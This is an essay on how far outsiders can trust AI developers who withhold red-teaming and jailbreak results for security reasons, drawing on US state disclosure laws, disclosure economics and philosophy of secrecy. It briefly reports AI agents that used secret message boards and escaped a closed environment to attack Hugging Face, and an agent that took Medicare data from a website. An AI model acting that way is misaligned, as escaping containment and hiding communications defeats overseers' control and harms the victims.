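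The developer then publishes a summary and the auditor's report, which it may also redact. If the auditor writes that the company had no good reason to hide its jailbreak results, the company might try to redact that sentence too. A court would probably find that security didn't require the redaction, but someone would first have to know about it. The state doesn't automatically find out, because the developer sends the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency the redacted version. Even if they ask to see the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted copy.

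This seems to be a design mistake. The auditor can read everything but can't order publication, while the attorney general can go to court but may not know what to complain about. The legislature could solve most of the problem by banning redactions to the auditor's conclusions about redactions. An auditor who needed to mention a dangerous detail could put it in a separate appendix.

The law does more to protect the auditor's independence than METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic could. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must also hire an auditor each year, whereas METR needs an invitation. But the developer chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired may hesitate to be harsh.

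### Incident reports

The audits don't cover the law's separate section on incident reporting. The state laws rely on developers to report their own incidents, and the laws keep those reports almost entirely confidential.

An incident report to one of the states can be very short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a plain statement of what happened. Officials may pass it on to other parts of government. In California, these include the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public instead gets an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the names. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

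The California Legislature justified this secrecy by saying that reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or interfere with the response to an incident. Some reports will, but the exemption covers every report, including one that contains only a date and a description of a problem the developer has already fixed, and it never expires. Someone who sued for a report would have little to argue, because the judge wouldn't need to ask whether releasing it was dangerous. The Freedom of Information Act generally requires federal agencies to remove the exempt parts of a record and release the rest, and California could have done the same with its incident reports.

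The EU has no such blanket exemption. People can ask the Commission for an incident report under its general rules on access to documents. The Commission may refuse to release it to protect, for example, public security or commercial interests, but the applicant can challenge the refusal in the EU's courts. Applicants may often lose, but a judge would still review the Commission's reason.

The state laws also define a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that developers won't have to report many of the incidents people have worried about. The definition covers four kinds of event:

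- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

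The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't qualify. As far as anyone knows, it injured nobody, and the agent took data from a website without deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the state deadlines had applied from that date, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August in New York or Illinois and by 27 August in California. But it would have reported to a state government, and these rules wouldn't have required it to tell Services Australia.

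The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. The agents used secret message boards and escaped from a closed environment, which might count as deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. But they did so during a hacking test, and OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 was already in force, but if OpenAI reported the attack to California, the public has no right to see the report or learn from it how the company interpreted the definition.

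Australia, which is planning its own mandatory reporting, could avoid these problems by requiring developers to report any break-in by their agents, however small the damage, to the government and the victim at the same time. The government could keep the technical details confidential until the victim had repaired the flaw and then publish the report.

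## Should a security reason be accepted when nobody outside can check it?

A reader who can't check a security reason should usually accept it only for a limited time and with conditions. Many readers are in this position, because developers choose whether to invite reviewers such as METR, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. These readers have only a statement like "we cannot say, for security reasons", which could hide a working exploit or a bad test score. Economists have modeled what a rational listener should infer from silence and how much bad news a believable excuse can hide.

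### Silence when disclosure is free

Suppose every developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A developer knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but it can't lie. Customers prefer developers they think are safer. If nobody published, customers would estimate every score at 50, the average, so every developer above 50 would publish. The silent developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. Customers' estimate for the silent developers would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only developers at the very bottom had nothing to gain by publishing.

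Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both showed how it works. Milgrom imagines a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but can't misreport any. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any data the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

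This result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Readers can see a marked redaction but often can't see what a summary leaves out, so a developer that marks its cuts may face more suspicion than one that quietly omits things. Regulators could correct this with a standard list of results that every developer must either report or mark as withheld.

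### What changes when disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the economist Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version for students at Stanford. A company publishes only if its true value, minus the cost, is at least as high as the value outsiders would assume if it stayed silent. If *c* is the cost and *T* is the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, then

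T − c = the average score below T

With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c.

Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would. Developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and listeners estimate their scores at 10. A developer with a score of 18 would be left with 8 if it published, so it prefers the 10 that listeners assume. A developer with a score of 30 would be left with 20, so it publishes.

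| Cost of publishing | Who stays silent | What listeners estimate from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody above 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Everyone below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Everyone below 50 | 25 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

Publishing might harm the developer by bringing blame and repair work if a published detail helped an attacker. The greater listeners believe this harm to be, the more bad news a developer can hide by staying silent. If they believe it is 10, they know that a silent developer scored below 20. If they believe it is 25, the score could be 5 or 45. If they believe it is 50 or more, they learn nothing from silence. Smith notes that the harm can also be commercial, such as giving competitors useful information. The calculation is the same either way, so listeners can't tell from the silence alone which harm the developer is avoiding.

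In the model, everyone knows the true cost of publishing, but an AI developer can exaggerate it. Suppose listeners believe the cost is 25, so they estimate a silent developer's score at 25. A developer whose true cost is zero will then publish scores above 25 and hide those below. The hidden scores average 12.5, so the exaggeration gains the developer an average of 12.5 points each time it stays silent.

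If listeners know that some developers exaggerate, they will trust the honest ones less too. Suppose half the developers would really lose 25 points by disclosing their scores, and the other half would lose nothing but claim the same loss. The score that listeners infer from silence then falls from 25 to about 17.7. The scores that honest developers hide average 21.3, so listeners underrate them by almost 4 points, while they overrate the exaggerators by about 9. Honest developers therefore have a selfish reason to want someone to check security claims.

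Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that it assumes the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the company has to report. The assumption is particularly doubtful for red-teaming, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses is more dangerous to publish than a clean result. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 25 for a developer with a score of 0 to nothing for one with a score of 100. Developers then stay silent only if they score below about 33, instead of 50, and listeners estimate silent developers' scores at about 17. If a developer claims that publishing its results would be very dangerous, listeners should take this as some evidence that the results are bad.

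Disclosure may also do the most harm where outsiders know least. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) model companies whose cost of disclosure rises with how much they know that outsiders don't. A developer with an unusually capable hacking model could easily be in this position, because it knows far more from its tests than the public does, and many of the details would be dangerous to publish.

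A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to report. Smith explains a model by Ronald Dye in which outsiders aren't sure whether the company has the information. If outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a developer never ran the test, developers that did run it can hide any score below about 31, even if publishing is free. A developer could remove this uncertainty by saying which tests it ran, which would reveal almost nothing to attackers.

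### Do people infer enough from silence?

People are less suspicious of silence than these models predict. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal the number or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

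Senders revealed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time but a 2 less than half the time. If unravelling worked, they would have revealed every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a sender said nothing. Instead, receivers tended to guess too high, so hiding a 2 was profitable.

| Group | Average hidden number | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, same role throughout | 1.73 | 2.24 |
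| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| Feedback after each round, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Receivers did notice that silence was bad news, because they guessed below 3 on average, and 3 is the average guess with no information. But they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or 3, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payments by ten, receivers made mistakes of about the same size. Playing as a sender in some rounds didn't correct the mistakes either.

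Feedback after each round helped. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who had learned the true number each time guessed 1.50 on average, when the average hidden number was 1.46. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some players overall statistics on how often senders had revealed each number, but those players' guesses didn't improve in the next five rounds.

Readers of system cards are mostly like the players without feedback, because they rarely find out what a developer withheld. This is a good reason to make developers publish redacted passages once the danger has passed, even if the details no longer matter much. Readers could then learn how often developers had cited security to withhold dangerous information and how often they had done so to hide a bad score. Seeing the passages might be more effective than a yearly statistic about unnecessary redactions.

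The experiment can't show how far regulators or journalists would overestimate a silent developer. They may be more suspicious than students playing a game. But senders in the game couldn't explain their silence, and a plausible security reason would probably make listeners judge it more generously.

A developer's good reputation may also lead readers to judge its silence too favourably. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public clue related to the sender's private information. When the clue was more favourable, receivers made higher guesses about senders who stayed silent, and senders disclosed less. Sometimes receivers ended up knowing less than they would have without the clue. An impressive benchmark score could similarly lead readers to think too well of a developer that withholds its jailbreak results.

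Readers may also infer too little from what a partial disclosure leaves out. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose one or two attributes. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious when only one was disclosed, but receivers didn't. A system card with 200 pages of results can make its few omissions seem unimportant, even though the developer chose them.

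### How many security claims are sound?

The models treat a developer's results as a single score, but counting individual claims is also useful. Suppose developers write 100 reports. Twenty contain details that are dangerous to publish, and another 20 contain details that are only embarrassing but that the developers also call dangerous. The developers publish the other 60 reports in full, so readers see 40 security claims, half of which are sound.

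Now suppose a reviewer makes spot checks, and fear of getting caught reduces the false claims from 20 to 4. Readers then see 24 claims, 20 of which (83%) are sound. The reviewer hasn't made any dangerous detail public, and readers have much better reason to believe even the claims that nobody checked.

The share also depends on how many details of a given kind are really dangerous. The table also includes a case in which only 5 of the 100 reports contain a dangerous detail.

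| Dangerous details | False claims | Share of claims that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 56% |

These numbers are assumptions, because nobody knows how many false security claims AI developers make. But they illustrate why a reader should judge a security claim partly by the kind of detail being withheld. The wording of a jailbreak that still works is usually dangerous to publish, so most security claims for withholding it are probably sound. Success rates are rarely dangerous to publish, so a reader should be suspicious when a developer cites security to withhold one, even if that developer is no less honest than its rivals.

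Spot checks will reduce false claims only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose hiding an embarrassing result is worth $1 million to a developer, and the reviewer checks one claim in ten. If the reviewer publishes any result it finds was wrongly withheld, the developer has a 90% chance of keeping its $1 million, so the penalty must exceed $9 million to make the lie unprofitable. If the reviewer checks one claim in four, a penalty of just over $3 million is enough. More frequent checks allow much smaller penalties, which matters because the state laws set low maximum fines.

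### Keeping a secret openly

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok treats secrecy as neither good nor bad in itself. People need some of it to protect their privacy and plans. But she is much more suspicious of secrecy by powerful institutions, because it lets them escape criticism and can damage their own judgement. If nobody outside an AI company can question its reasons, its staff may sincerely come to believe that anything embarrassing to the company is dangerous to disclose.

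One test for such reasons comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the test applies to the maxim and not to the action itself, so it may still allow actual secrets. A developer could announce the rule "we withhold working exploits until the software's makers have fixed the flaws" and still follow it. But the rule "we describe embarrassing results as dangerous" would fail once announced, because nobody would believe the developer's next claim that a result was dangerous.

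Kant's test can show that a rule is wrong, but passing it doesn't show that a rule is right. It also can't reveal a developer's motive, so a developer could announce a good rule about exploits and then use it to hide a bad score. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that officials are more likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to become public. This is another argument for putting expiry dates on AI developers' secrets.

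Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that citizens can't hold officials responsible for a policy they know nothing about, but that some policies don't work if everyone knows the details. His most useful point is that the decision to keep a secret can itself be public. For example, a town can openly debate whether its police should use unmarked cars while keeping the number plates secret. Residents who dislike the policy can vote against it, and speeding drivers still don't know which cars to avoid.

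AI developers could follow this advice without revealing dangerous details by stating what kinds of information they withhold, who decides, on what grounds, and how long the secrecy lasts. OpenAI's phrase "not suitable for public disclosure" gives almost none of this information. Readers who had it could object to an overly broad rule without seeing what was withheld.

Thompson was writing about governments, however, and customers don't elect a company's managers. Even for governments, philosophers disagree about whether voters can authorise what they can't see. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, which revisits his defence, asks whether secret uses of power by democratic states can be legitimate at all. A company that publishes its secrecy rules still hasn't given the public any say in them. Legislatures can supply some of the missing authority by debating which grounds for redaction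 to allow, as those of California, New York and Illinois have done. But they left each redaction decision to the developer, so someone still has to check whether it follows the rules.

### Deference, rejection and provisional acceptance

When a developer says "we cannot say, for security reasons," a listener can defer to the developer, reject the claim, or accept it provisionally. The table shows how each response treats the five premises of the secrecy argument.

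| Premise | Deference | Rejection | Provisional acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack the detail and would not soon find it | The developer knows best | Unproven | Accept until a set date, then look again |
| The detail would materially help them | The developer knows best | Unproven | The developer must explain how |
| The harm outweighs the benefits of publication | The developer can weigh both | The public's interest comes first | A confidential reader also judges what the public is missing |
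| No narrower release would avoid the harm | The developer would have found one | The developer should find one | The developer publishes what it safely can |
| Security is the real reason | Trust the developer | Assume that it isn't | The reader checks, and misuse has a penalty |

Two good arguments support deferring to the developer. It knows its model, safeguards and repairs better than anyone else, and it will get much of the blame if a published detail leads to an attack. Its opinion is therefore valuable on whether a detail would help an attacker, but less so on whether attackers already have the detail, since the developer can't see everything they share.

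Developers get blamed for leaks but rarely for excessive secrecy. Suppose publishing a result has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that would cost the developer $100 million, an expected cost of $1 million. If customers would gain $5 million from knowing the result, and the attack would harm nobody else, publishing is worth it overall. But the developer gets none of the $5 million, so even an honest one might keep the result secret.

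Under pure deference, nobody checks a developer's security reasons, so customers are unlikely to learn of an exaggeration and punish it. This weakens one possible argument for deference, which is that developers will avoid exaggerating because getting caught would make people distrust all their later claims. Such distrust could badly hurt a company that sells to banks and governments, but only if the exaggeration is discovered. Deference is therefore reasonable on narrow technical questions, but not on whether secrecy serves the public or whether security is the developer's real motive.

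One answer is to **reject** any security reason that outsiders can't check. Outsiders can't tell a sound claim from a false one, and a developer with something to hide gains whenever they believe a false one. If outsiders give these claims no weight, a false claim gains the developer nothing. Outsiders also don't need to settle difficult questions about what attackers know.

But rejecting every claim would do harm if it meant forcing developers to publish. In the example of 100 reports, it would release 20 dangerous details along with the 20 embarrassing ones. Developers might also run fewer tests. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data about their products so that nobody can later demand it. Developers who do publish may hide bad news in complicated reports. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) ran an experiment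 in which senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make their reports. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made mistakes.

A listener can reject a claim without demanding publication. For example, a hospital could assume that a withheld jailbreak rate is bad and buy another product. The developer could then publish the rate, invite a reviewer or accept the loss of business. This approach works well when suitable reviewers are available and customers have a choice, but less well when a small developer can't get a reviewer or every supplier withholds the same figure.

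**Provisional acceptance** tries to keep the dangerous details secret while making false claims harder to sustain. It has four conditions:

- **A stated reason:** the developer says what kind of detail it is withholding and how that detail would help an attacker.
- **An expiry date:** the claim lapses on that date unless the developer gives a fresh reason to renew it.
- **A confidential reader:** someone independent reads the detail and tells the public whether the reason is sound and whether the omission is material, as METR did for Anthropic's reports.
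- **A penalty for misuse:** a developer that makes false claims pays a fine or has to get the reader's approval before any further redactions.

The most worrying objection is that developers could treat these conditions as a formality. A developer could write "public safety" in every box, renew each claim when it expires and choose a reader who hopes to be hired again. Listeners might then trust a bad claim more than they would have trusted a bare refusal to answer. Chen and Jin's experiment makes this more plausible, because a favourable public signal led people to think too well of senders who stayed silent.

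However, the conditions create a record that outsiders can examine, which a bare refusal does not. Outsiders can count how often a developer renews its claims, how many passages it eventually publishes, and how many of those had really been dangerous. If most of the published passages turn out to be embarrassing test scores, outsiders have grounds to reject the developer's other claims. The conditions could still become a formality if nobody enforces the expiry dates, so the penalty should also apply to a developer that misses one without explanation.

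Provisional acceptance also requires listeners to decide separately whether the detail should stay secret and whether to believe a conclusion that depends on it. Developers often combine these questions. Suppose the developer of the film assistant writes, "We can't publish our jailbreak results for security reasons, but they show that the risk is low." A listener can agree to wait for the results without agreeing that the risk is low. Until a confidential reader has seen the results, a customer should plan as if they were unfavourable. This protects the customer from a false claim without reducing security, and gives an honest developer a reason to find a confidential reader.

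Provisional acceptance is therefore better than either alternative in most cases, but it is harder to apply when the developer can't explain its reason, when the danger comes from a combination of details, or when the developer also refuses to tell its regulator.

### A reason that would reveal the secret

The reason for keeping a red-teaming result secret can itself be an information hazard. Suppose red-teamers discover that a model can explain how to turn an ordinary cleaning product into a weapon, using a method nobody seems to have thought of before. If the developer said it was withholding a result about cleaning products, people would start looking for the method.

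Accepting a security reason without checking it would protect the secret, but it would also let any developer use security as an excuse. Rejecting the reason would force an honest developer to reveal the hazard or look dishonest. If the reason were accepted provisionally, the developer could publicly give a general label such as "biological or chemical hazard", tell only the confidential reader the specific reason, and set a date for reviewing the claim. This applies Thompson's advice to reasons, because the public can debate the rule that allows unstated reasons without hearing the reasons themselves.

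The exception that lets a developer withhold its reason for a redaction needs a limit, because it is easy to overuse. The developer should publish how often it uses the exception. If 2 of its 40 redactions have unstated reasons, that seems plausible, but 30 would suggest that it was avoiding explanations. The label on these redactions should also cover several kinds of hazard, or attackers could work out the secret from the label.

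If nobody outside the developer has the expertise and clearance to check a security reason, outsiders should lean towards accepting secrecy when the possible harm is very large. Needlessly redacting details about a poison would harm the public much less than a new weapon would. Outsiders still shouldn't take the developer's word that its safeguards make the model safe.

### Harmless details that become dangerous together

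A developer may say that a detail is harmless alone but would complete a puzzle for an attacker. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in one of 40,000 programs, and the developer considers publishing three facts about it: that hospitals use the program, that its maker is Norwegian, and that its engineers wrote it in a certain programming language. The first fact is true of one program in 20, the second of one in 100, and the third of one in 20. If the facts are independent, each leaves at least 400 candidates, but all three together leave

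40,000 / (20 × 100 × 20) = 1

Facts that each look trivial can still be dangerous in combination. But a developer could use this argument to withhold almost anything, because any fact might be the last one an attacker needs. Always deferring to the argument will end in total secrecy, though rejecting it every time will sometimes help attackers find the program.

The developer should therefore show its confidential reader the other pieces of information, say which are already public, and explain what an attacker could do with the whole set. The reader can then try to work out the secret from those pieces. If he can't come close, the argument is probably too speculative. He should also see the developer's earlier reports, since small disclosures could add up over several years.

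Even when facts could be combined to reveal a secret, that rarely justifies withholding all of them. The developer should withhold the one that best protects the secret with the least loss to the public. For example, if it leaves out only the maker's nationality, 100 candidates remain, and hospitals still learn that the flaw could affect them. Readers should allow some margin for error, because attackers may be better than they are at combining facts, especially with help from AI models. But readers should ask for stronger evidence if the missing fact would also embarrass the developer.

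### The same claim to the public and the regulator

Developers sometimes give their regulator the same security reason for secrecy that they gave the public. This should make people much more suspicious, because attackers can read a public report, but a regulator can read the details in confidence. A good reason not to publish a jailbreak is therefore usually a bad reason to hide it from the regulator. The developer's argument depends on the premise that no narrower form of release would avoid the harm, which is very likely false.

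Verrecchia's model can show how large the difference is. Suppose publishing a result would do the developer 25 points of harm, so developers scoring below 50 stay silent in public. If the regulator has a 2% chance of leaking the result, and a leak would do as much harm as publication, the expected harm from showing it to the regulator is only 0.5 points. Only developers scoring below 1 would then have a security reason to stay silent. The regulator should treat a developer's silence with extreme scepticism, much as Milgrom's buyer would.

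A developer could answer that the regulator has weak computer security, or that officials are hostile and might misuse what they learn. Both are possible, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed how little the two sides may trust each other. But the regulator could read the material at the developer's offices without taking a copy, which would reduce the chance of a leak. If the concern is the officials, the developer could propose another public body or an independent expert whom both sides accept. A developer that refuses all of these options is asking the regulator to take its word, and the regulator shouldn't give it credit for any safety claim that depends on the missing result.

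The developer might also tell the public that a passage is dangerous but tell the regulator that it is a trade secret. Only the regulator would see both explanations, and it could announce that they didn't match without revealing the passage.
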